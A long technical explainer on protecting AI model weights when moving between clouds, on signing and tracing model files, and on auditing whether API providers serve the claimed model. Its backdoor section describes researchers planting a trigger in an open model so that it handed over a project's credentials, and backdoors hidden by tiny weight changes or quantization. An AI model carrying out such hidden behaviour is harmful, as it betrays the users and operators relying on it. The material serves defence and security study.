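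The model also loses its cached conversations. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new word. A model with 80 layers might store 8 pairs of 128-number lists in each layer. At two bytes per number, that comes to

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

or about 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The text of that conversation takes up less than a megabyte, so it is usually easier to send the text and let the new server read it again. The text is private too, so the sender has to encrypt it with a key that only the new server's TEE can use. If the law requires the conversation to stay in a particular country, it may not be allowed to move at all.

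Finally, copies of the weights can remain at the old site. When a TEE shuts down, the keys to its memory disappear and the contents become unreadable, but the encrypted file may survive in backups or on a retired disk. Attestation can show what a machine is running, but it can't show that no other copy exists. The owner can destroy the old data key, which makes the remaining files useless unless somebody has already stolen the key. In this example the old site belongs to the owner, so the owner can also check the disks directly, but it won't be able to do that when it leaves the AMD cloud.

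### On to accelerators without equivalent attestation

A few months later, the owner moves the model to a third cloud, which has spare capacity on accelerators of its own design. The main processors have a TEE, but outsiders can't verify which firmware the accelerators run or how they protect their memory. Judging by public documentation, this is close to the situation with Amazon's Trainium and the TPUs that Google's customers can rent today.

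The owner can calculate new reference measurements for the main processors, but has nothing to compare for the accelerators. A valid report from the main processor is not a substitute, because protection inside a virtual machine doesn't necessarily extend to data on its way to an accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel plans to add that protection with its TDX Connect feature, but has given no date. The accelerator would also have to support it.

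Under the existing key policy, the broker gets no valid accelerator report, so it withholds the key and the model doesn't start. If the owner needs the capacity, it can write an exception for this site. The main processor's attestation then shows only that the right loader received the key. After the loader passes the weights to the accelerators, the owner depends on its contract with the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's fallback for such accelerators reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

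An exception for the most valuable model is hard to justify, because its weights would then have only the third cloud's weaker protection. The owner could instead send a less capable model there and keep the most valuable one on the AMD cloud.

The location evidence also gets weaker. A list of approved processors can identify the main processor but not the accelerators connected to it. The broker's log shows that the owner made an exception and released the key, but any evidence of what happened to the weights afterwards is in the provider's logs, which the provider's staff could alter.

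The new accelerators may use a different number format and memory layout, so they can't reuse cached conversations. They may also give slightly different answers to the same prompt. The weights may need conversion, which creates another file whose hash doesn't match the original. The owner should convert them on its own machines so that the provider doesn't also receive a readable original.

When the owner leaves the third cloud, unencrypted weights may remain in the accelerators' memory or in crash reports, the files a program writes when it fails. Destroying the encryption key doesn't protect these copies, so the owner has to trust the provider to erase them.

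### Protections that stay with the building

Model weights keep their encryption and signatures when they move to another provider, but lose the protection of the original site's guards, background checks and alarms. An owner that required two people present whenever anyone opened a server in its own cluster has to negotiate the same rule with each new provider. The owner also has to check whether each provider's security matches its own, as RAND requires at SL3, because no attestation covers this.

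Monitoring also has to start again. After a year in one cluster, the owner's security team knows what normal traffic looks like and which technicians usually come in at night. At a new site, it lacks that experience and may not have access to the provider's monitoring data. Theft is therefore easier in the first weeks after a move, especially because engineers are copying large files and have temporary access.

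Some protections are specific to one provider's hardware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes custom motherboards that help protect Google's servers against physical attacks. An owner who moves a virtual machine to another provider loses the protection of these motherboards, even if the new processor is identical.

Physical protection matters more since researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack called DDRop. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack uses an interposer costing less than $200 to silently drop some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor reads old encrypted data as if it were current. The researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations on Intel's TDX, but the effect on AMD's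 SEV-SNP was more limited. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the hardware, and there is no simple software patch. A workload's safety from this attack after a move therefore depends on who has physical access to the new provider's servers.

### How long one terabyte takes to leave

A limit on outbound traffic also belongs to the site. It can't prevent a theft, but it can slow one down enough for somebody to notice. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the connection carries *B* bits per second, copying them out takes

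*t* = 8*S* / *B* seconds.

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days and six hours. A security team that investigates an alarm the next morning would be far too late to stop the faster copy but would have more than a week left to stop the slower one.

The lower limit of 10 megabits per second can still carry roughly 310,000 tokens of text per second, at about 4 bytes per token and before encryption and network overhead. A site that serves only text may therefore not need a faster outbound connection. RAND's suggested limit of 5% of the weights per year is far stricter. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model.

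These times assume that the thief takes the complete file from one site. Every site holds the same weights, so a thief who has broken into ten sites can take a different tenth from each. If each site limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the thief could copy the whole model in about 22 hours. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can also compress the weights first, and halving their size halves the time. An owner that adds a provider should therefore set the limits for all its sites together and compare their traffic, which is difficult when each provider monitors only its own network.

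A move can also give someone a reason to lift the limit on outbound bandwidth. Sending the model from the old site to the new one within an hour takes about 2.2 gigabits per second, more than 200 times the lower limit. The owner can avoid this by sending the encrypted file from separate storage, so that the old site never needs a fast outbound connection and the new one needs only a fast inbound connection.

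### Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the clearest documented case of a company taking a confidential inference design to another company's hardware. Apple launched it in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. In 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud, where some new workloads use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still runs the original system, with Google Cloud as a second site.

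According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the requirements did not change. For example, the system must not keep users' data after answering a request, nobody may have privileged access to the system while it runs, and an attacker must not be able to single out a particular user. Apple also kept some software patterns, such as restarting shared inference software frequently. Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved cryptographically.

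Most of the underlying layers had to change. Apple doesn't rely only on TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode to stop attacks from the host, so it also applies its rules to the host's software. That software has to be open to inspection, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed an open-source version for this purpose. An ordinary cloud customer usually can't inspect its provider's host software this way.

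Apple also keeps a cryptographic ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Entries can be added but not removed, so an unlisted server can't join the service unnoticed. For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust (the hardware or keys on which all the other checks depend) from independent companies. An attacker who has stolen an Intel key, as in TEE.fail, should therefore still fail the second check.

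These measures address several of the problems in the example, but Apple's announcement said the system would reach its full set of protections gradually over the summer preview period. The announcement also doesn't mention recording which building each server is in. In the Apple forum thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked what evidence would show where the service had processed a given request.

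Apple's situation is only partly comparable to that of a developer protecting its weights. Apple's promises are about users' data, and Google helped build the models, so keeping the weights secret from Google was not the stated purpose. Apple also had the bargaining power to get Google to develop new host software with it. A smaller company that rents a few hundred servers would probably have to accept the provider's standard product.

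### Which guarantees survive

The table compares live migration between TDX servers at one provider with a restart at another provider. The live migration entries assume that both servers have all current fixes.

| Guarantee | Live migration | Restart at another provider | What the owner must re-establish after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored weights are secret | Survives | Survives while the key is secret | A separate data key for the new site |
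| The weights are secret in use | Survives for the virtual machine's memory, but GPU memory needs a new check | Survives only if the new processors and accelerators protect them | Attestation of every server and accelerator, with new minimum versions |
| The weights file is unaltered | Survives | Survives unless the new chips need a conversion | A signature on the converted file |
| Only approved code runs | Survives | Fails | Reference measurements for the new processors and firmware |
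| Only approved machines get the key | Depends on the migration policy, because the virtual machine takes its keys along | The broker survives, but its rules don't | Rules for the new site, and removal of the old ones |
| The machine is in a known place | Fails unless the new server is on the owner's list | Fails | A new processor list, provider certificate or inspection |
| The audit trail is complete | Depends on the provider's records | Survives only for the owner's own logs | Access to the new provider's logs, and an export of the old ones |
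| Cached conversations are available and private | Survives for the virtual machine's memory | Fails | Encrypted transfer of the text, which the model reads again |
| Only one copy is running | Survives | Fails | Confirmation that the old copy has stopped |
| No usable copy remains at the old site | Survives, because the old memory stays encrypted | Nobody can prove it | Destruction of the old key, and a contract that requires erasure |
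| Staff vetting, monitoring and physical security | Survive if the same rules cover both servers | Fail | Contract terms and inspections |
| Outbound traffic is limited | Survives if the same limit covers both servers | Fails | A new limit, set for all sites together |

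## Proving that the weights are the ones the developer released

A developer can sign its weights with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a copy is identical to the one the developer signed. The signature remains valid when the file moves to another provider, as long as nobody converts the file.

Encrypted weights need a signature too, because anyone who has the data key can alter them and re-encrypt them without AES-256-GCM detecting the change. If the loader checks the developer's signature, an attacker who steals the data key can read the weights but can't get the loader to accept an altered version. The developer should build its public key into the loader, so that the loader's measurement covers the key and the provider can't substitute its own.

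### From many files to one signature

A large model consists of many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and IBM, advises against signing each file separately. Otherwise somebody could combine genuine weights from one version with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI recommends signing a manifest, a list of all the files and their hashes:

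1. The developer hashes every file. It can hash many at once and split very large ones into portions.
2. It lists the names and hashes in a fixed order and format, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file next to the model.
4. The recipient checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the signer.
5. The recipient hashes its own copies and compares each result with the manifest.

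Suppose a model has 500 billion weights of two bytes each, or one terabyte, stored in 200 files. With one 32-byte hash per file, the hashes take up only 6,400 bytes. A recipient that needs only some of the files can check just those. It should reject any file that isn't in the manifest, because an extra file could contain code that runs when the model loads.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) standardises this procedure. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with help from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. OMS works with any model format because it stores the signature in a separate file.

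### Identities and public logs

The recipient also has to know whose key made the signature. OMS accepts ordinary key pairs and company certificates, but their owners have to guard the private keys for as long as they use them. Anyone who steals such a key can sign malicious models in the owner's name.

OMS also supports Sigstore, a signing system that avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that Sigstore records identities and signatures in a public log, which recipients consult when they check a file. A developer can search the log for signatures in its name that it never made. Someone who takes over the developer's account can still sign files, but the log makes the misuse much harder to hide. A developer with an unreleased model may still prefer its own keys, since a log entry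 could reveal that the model exists.

NVIDIA is the best-documented user of OMS signatures. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has one, which made NGC the first major model hub to offer them. NVIDIA also signs the models in NIM, its packaged services for running models. The practice could spread to a much larger hub, because NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

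Customers who use a closed model through an API can't check a signature on its weights, because they don't have the files to hash. The check has to happen on the server, in software the developer trusts.

### When a conversion changes every hash

Suppose a provider wants to run the one-terabyte model on chips with less memory. It quantizes the model, which means storing each weight with less precision. If the new format has steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.1374 rounds to 0.14 and is stored as 14 steps. Each weight now takes one byte instead of two, which halves the model to 500 gigabytes.

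The provider then rearranges the weights into eight files, one for each accelerator. This changes none of the numbers but puts the bytes in a different order, so the hashes change again. The developer's signature on the original manifest is still valid, but that manifest doesn't list any of the eight new files.

A signed record of each conversion can link them again. In the table, *r* is a root hash, a single hash computed from a whole manifest.

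| Step | Files | Root hash | Signed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 200 files, 1 TB | *r*₀ | Developer: *r*₀ is our model |
| Quantization | 100 files, 500 GB | *r*₁ | Provider: we made *r*₁ from *r*₀ with this tool |
| Rearrangement | 8 files, 500 GB | *r*₂ | Provider: we made *r*₂ from *r*₁ with this tool |

A recipient hashes the eight files to get *r*₂, then follows the records back to *r*₀, checking each signature. If a record is missing, the recipient can't connect the files to the developer's release.

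However, the hashes don't prove that the provider told the truth. It could quantize a different model, call the result *r*₁ and sign the same statement. The recipient would at least know whom to blame if the fraud were discovered. CoSAI's approach relies on this accountability. Recipients decide which signers to trust, and stop trusting those who make false claims.

Anyone with the original weights can check the provider's quantization by repeating it with the same tool, provided that the tool produces identical output every time. Checking a rearrangement is easier, because reversing it should give exactly the files corresponding to *r*₁. The developer of a secret model doesn't want outsiders to have the original weights, but it can run the conversion in a TEE, using an attested tool that reports the hashes of its input and output. Alternatively, the developer can convert the weights itself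 and sign the result, so that recipients don't have to trust the provider's conversion.

### A draft internet standard

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a standard format for records of a model's training data, released weights, any quantization, deployment and outputs. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can replace an early record without breaking the later links.

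The draft hashes each tensor (a block of weights, such as those of one layer) rather than each file. This makes some conversion records unnecessary, because moving whole tensors between files doesn't change their hashes. Quantizing a tensor or splitting it across eight chips still changes the hashes.

A quantization record contains hashes of the original model, the new model and the tool. It also gives the largest error and the mean squared error in each layer, and recipients should reject a model with unusually large errors. This would catch a crude substitution, but a small change could escape. Suppose somebody alters 0.02% of a layer's weights, and each altered weight is off by ten times the typical rounding error. The mean squared error is then

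0.9998 + 0.0002 × 10² ≈ 1.02

times its normal value, an increase of only 2%. The largest error is a better warning sign, unless honest rounding produces errors of that size elsewhere in the layer. The party that did the conversion also reports the errors, so it can simply lie about them.

A provider can convert a model honestly and still produce a malicious one. Sharif cites research in which a model seemed harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. In that case, the provider could use the right tool, report normal errors and sign a truthful record.

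The draft's procedure for checking the full chain goes from the deployment record to the released weights without checking the quantization record. The deployment record contains a hardware attestation and the hash of the weights, but the draft doesn't require the attestation to cover that hash. A provider could therefore pair a genuine attestation with the hash of weights that the machine never loaded. On an Intel machine, the loader could prevent this by adding the hash to a runtime register before requesting the attestation.

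Sharif reports no tests, and the draft is one author's proposal rather than an adopted standard. The March version expired on 2 October 2026.

### A gate for models

Somebody has to act on all this evidence. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that every model, adapter, dataset or software package has to pass before an organisation trains with it or deploys it. The gate checks signed claims of two kinds:

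- **Training claims** identify the data, code, settings and computing environment that produced the model.
- **Release claims** give the model's hash, file format, scan results and any code it contains, along with the permissions it needs.

The signer ties these claims to the model's hash, so nobody can attach a good safety record to a different file. The gate then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reason.

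In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that can run code during loading. The gate scans the file and quarantines it, with a request for a safer format or better evidence. If the organisation has a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious files, it can load the model there. The gate would then block the model if it unexpectedly tried to contact the internet.

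This is a position paper with a plan for testing but no results yet. Tan and colleagues intend to try the gate on a reproduction of an attack on PyTorch (a popular machine-learning library), on malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and on models with backdoors. They will measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which matters just as much because a gate that quarantines every unsigned model could score well on the first measure while making a lot of work for staff.

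A developer can also sign a false claim about its training data. The gate would confirm the signature, but detecting the false claim would require other evidence.

### Checking weights on the GPU

Ordinary signature checks hash the files on the main processor, and the software then copies the weights to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that an attacker could alter the weights between the check and the copy. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into the GPU, so the main processor never handles them.

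Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of small GPU tasks hash the blocks at the same time. Sentry then combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 gigabytes, which makes about a million blocks and 20 rounds of combining.

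| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of Sentry's best design, compared with the main processor | 11 to 269 times as fast |
| The same with SHA-256 on the main test GPU | Up to 30 times as fast |
| Extra GPU memory for the largest model | 54 megabytes |
| Time to sign a single hash | About 9 milliseconds |

SHA-256 gains less from the GPU because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The comparison also overstates the GPU's advantage, since the CPU software hashed the data sequentially even though the chip had 64 cores. Hashing many files at once, as CoSAI's manifest allows, would narrow the gap.

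The main processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash the largest test model. At that rate, hashing a one-terabyte model in a single sequence would take about 50 minutes. Eight GPUs running at Sentry's best speed would need less than two seconds, although Gan and Ghodsi didn't test any model close to that size. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, so it can't check the copies of Claude on TPUs or Trainium.

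It also checks the weights only as they load, and it relies on the machine running the check to be trustworthy. A faulty program or a malicious device could later change the weights in GPU memory. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs therefore want to repeat the check while the model runs, and one of their example commands does so every 30 seconds. At Sentry's best speed, this would occupy the GPUs roughly 5% of the time. An attacker could still change the weights just after one check and restore them before the next.

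Spoczynski and Melara estimate that their method cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. They also mention a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is harder to believe because it would mean hashing more than a terabyte per second, faster than Sentry's main test GPU can read its memory.

Their sample code for PyTorch has the weakness they set out to remove. It reads and hashes the model file, then reads it again to load the model into CPU memory. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads gets altered weights past the check. A safer loader would hash the same copy that the GPU will use.

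A provider that controls the machine can also replace the checking program with one that always reports success. Spoczynski and Melara list tamper-proof checking as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's planned protection for accelerators.

### Backdoors with a valid signature

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a particular trigger. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model whose weights Alibaba published. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that when they ran the modified model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials once it encountered the trigger. The researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor.

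A recipient that required Alibaba's signature would detect the altered files, because they would no longer match Alibaba's manifest and the attacker couldn't sign a new one in Alibaba's name. But an attacker can publish the altered model under another name with their own valid signature, and a recipient that accepts any valid signature would install it.

Even a tiny change to the weights invalidates the original signature. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor called BadEngram in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In one experiment, they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Such a small change may not affect ordinary tests, but it does change the hash.

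A signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. If a company signs a sabotaged model without noticing, every later signature check succeeds. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, which would expose changes between those two points but not sabotage during training. HiddenLayer cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature.

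A company could honestly sign its own version of a base model without knowing that the base contained a backdoor. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) notes that a publisher's identity shows who released a model but not everything the publisher derived it from. Cisco suggests that buyers could ask for a bill of materials listing what went into a model, and combine it with technical checks.

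*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026 for companies that run published models themselves. Help Net Security reports that the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing cannot show which file they have. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

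Confirming a model's origin does not replace testing its behaviour. On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. It can reveal known weaknesses, but testing is very hard to use to find a secret trigger, an input that makes the model behave abnormally. A trigger of eight random letters and digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values, and the model may behave normally for all but one.

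Companies therefore also need to limit the damage that a backdoored model could do. The guidance recommends restricting access, filtering inputs and outputs, and keeping people in charge of important decisions. Tan and colleagues also recommend giving each model only the permissions it needs and controlling its internet connections. In the ProjectDiscovery attack, the model couldn't have handed over the credentials if it had lacked permission to read them.

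## Checking that a provider runs the model it claims to run

Customers who buy inference through an API can judge the model only by its answers. A single poor answer rarely shows whether the provider substituted a cheaper model, set up the right model badly, or ran the right model properly and it made an occasional mistake.

### Errors at honest hosts

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. How much the answers degraded depended on which servers handled a request.

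The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs affected TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API but not the outside platforms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, a compiler fault, sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

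Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the company's evaluations missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The technical detail makes that claim believable, but customers had no way to check it.

When a developer publishes its weights, many more companies can make mistakes in running the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, tested outside hosts of the model on tool calls, which are requests the model makes to other programs, such as a search engine. The tester sends Moonshot's official prompts to the host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts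 reached only 61 to 72% similarity.

A host can do even worse than that with the genuine weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2 on the vLLM serving program and counted 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's API. vLLM was leaving out the marker for the start of the model's reply. It also garbled the prompt when an earlier message was empty and threw away tool calls whose names had a slightly unusual format. After repairs to the prompt template, the count rose to 1,007. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot blocks these on its own API with an extra program.

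Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot traced many reports of odd benchmark scores for a later model to wrong sampling settings, then enforced the right settings on its own API. Further tests showed widespread differences between its API and third-party ones. Moonshot now has six tests for hosts, including long mathematics problems that reveal faults that don't show up in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

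### Resellers that may sell a different model

Most of the evidence of deliberate substitution comes from a less reputable part of the market: "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers.

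The team tested 24 endpoints (each the address for one model at one service) across three popular resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to specially written questions with the typical answers of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google's API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues note that a low score shows only that the reseller's service differs from the official one. A fingerprint that matches another specific model is evidence of substitution, but not proof, and it doesn't show what the operator intended. The team chose the three resellers partly for their popularity, so the failure rate doesn't describe the whole shadow market, let alone AWS or Google Cloud.

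### Why two honest servers disagree

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different hardware or software because computers round numbers, so a customer can't verify a provider just by checking that its answers match those of a trusted copy. Suppose a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100. It rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A model does billions of such additions for every token, and different chips and programs do them in different orders.

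The order of additions can change even on one machine, because a busy server answers several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software groups its additions. In a September 2025 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines identified varying load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason that services give different answers to the same prompt. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the token it scores highest. Higher temperatures add more randomness. Special software can make all 1,000 answers identical on fixed hardware, but a customer comparing two clouds rarely has that setup.

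Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured the effect of serving software by changing only the program that ran the model and keeping the weights, settings and type of GPU the same. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.87% with another, Ollama. Rounding was only part of the cause, since some programs also had different default settings. One changed token near the start of an answer can change the rest of it.

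A checker therefore has to allow some difference, and a dishonest provider can try to stay within the allowance.

### Comparing outputs statistically

Model Equality Testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares two collections of answers instead of two single answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how it works. The checker collects answers to the same prompts from the provider (*A*) and from a trusted copy (*B*). It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, averages this count over many pairs, and calculates

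*D* = *s*_AA + *s*_BB − 2*s*_AB,

where *s*_AA and *s*_BB are the averages within each collection and *s*_AB is the average between them. If answers match in 12 positions within each collection but only 9 between them, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For two copies of the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be luck, the checker shuffles the answers between the collections many times and counts how often *D* comes out as large.

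This test works poorly against subtle changes. When Cai and colleagues replaced small models with quantized versions, it usually caught the change only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it was set to wrongly flag an honest provider. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because the models correctly reported their family name but almost never their size or whether they had been quantized.

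The newest audit is meant for a provider that substitutes only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the fact that honest hosts choose different temperatures and other settings, which shift all their answers together. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that look odd. The audit has three steps:

1. Run the claimed model over each returned answer and calculate *z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²). Here *sₜ* is how surprising the model finds token *t*, *Hₜ* is how surprising it would expect a token to be at that point, and *σₜ*² is the variance.
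2. Find the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes the effect of the host's settings.
3. Count the answers that still have a *z* above 3. If there are more than honest settings would produce, flag the provider. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

On 26 endpoints that ran the claimed model, the audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When the provider used a different model for 10% of 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Mei and colleagues adapted Model Equality Testing and a 2025 rank-based test to the same conditions with short answers, and neither detected any substitution. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

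The audit rarely detects some substitutions. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, the audit caught it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even with a quarter of the requests substituted. A provider with spare old servers might make this substitution. All three endpoints with Qwen weights quantized to 4 bits also passed almost every audit. However, in 79 to 99% of runs, the audit flagged a host that openly adds its own standing instructions to every prompt, so a flag is a reason to question the provider rather than proof of substitution.

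The checker needs the weights to calculate *z*, so customers can't run this audit on a model whose weights are secret. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an alternative for them. The checker builds a fingerprint of each model from a reference endpoint they trust, then tests whether a reseller's answers fit it and estimates what share of requests goes to another model. The 16 models in the paper's main benchmark include Claude and GPT models. A customer could compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's own API in the same way. The comparison alone wouldn't show which of the two is at fault, and in August 2025 Anthropic's own API had more errors than Bedrock.

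### Recomputing an answer

A checker with the weights can learn much more from each token by repeating the provider's calculation. The model gives every candidate for the next token a score. The serving software then adds random noise to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. A random number generator produces the noise from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise.

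Karvonen and colleagues use this in Token-DiFR. The checker runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the provider's answer, adds the same noise, and calculates for each token

*δ* = (highest total) − (total of the token the provider returned).

Suppose "grey" has a total of 3.40 and "blue" has 3.30. If the provider returned "grey", *δ* is 0. If it returned "blue", *δ* is 0.10, which rounding could explain. If it returned a word with a total of −2, *δ* is 5.4, and many such tokens mean something is wrong. Honest servers matched the checker on more than 98% of tokens.

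Three hundred tokens, less than a page of text, were enough to distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as storing cached conversations at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The hardest change to detect was raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one Qwen model. When the honest servers used a mix of GPUs, the standard score couldn't reliably detect this change even with 10,000 tokens.

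Checking takes little compute because the checker processes a finished answer three to five times as fast as a provider writes one, and it needs to check only a sample. The provider must let customers choose the seed and must disclose exactly how it adds the noise.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, doesn't need a shared seed. The provider sends a short record of the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer, and the checker recomputes them. Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, instead compresses the internal values with a random projection. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes of extra data per token, while TOPLOC needed 32.

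Matching internal values prove that the real model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, run the real one over it once, and send the correct values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the reason to cheat, because the provider still has to run the real model. But by their figures, reading text is several times cheaper than writing it, so the provider may still save some money. Token-DiFR would catch this because the cheaper model would pick different tokens.

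The team also tested Token-DiFR on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, at temperature zero so that the test didn't need seeds. Results from Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with the precision they advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference.

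Both recomputation methods need the weights, so when the weights are secret, the developer is the natural checker. If Amazon disclosed the seeds, Anthropic could send requests to Bedrock as an ordinary customer and recompute the answers on its own machines. Bedrock's customers would then have to trust Anthropic's report of the result.

### Proofs of computation

Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted checker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes verifiable computing, in which whoever runs a program produces a proof that it ran correctly. Checking the proof typically takes far less work than running the program again. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns only that the program ran correctly. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and the provider proves that the committed weights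 produced a given answer from a given prompt. The customer can check the proof without the weights, so this method works well for secret models.

The obstacle is the time the provider needs to produce a proof. The software has to translate every step of the model into equations over whole numbers, and some common functions don't translate neatly. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At one pass per token, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

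*Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) surveys newer systems that are faster or prove less. NANOZK, from March 2026, proves each layer separately, with 5.5 kilobytes of proof per layer and a checking time of 24 milliseconds. A method from the company Ritual makes the provider commit to a record of the whole calculation and then reveal a few randomly chosen paths through it. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but a single check can miss a fault, so the customer needs many checks. A third approach accepts every answer unless somebody disputes it within about a week, which is too long to wait when using a chatbot.

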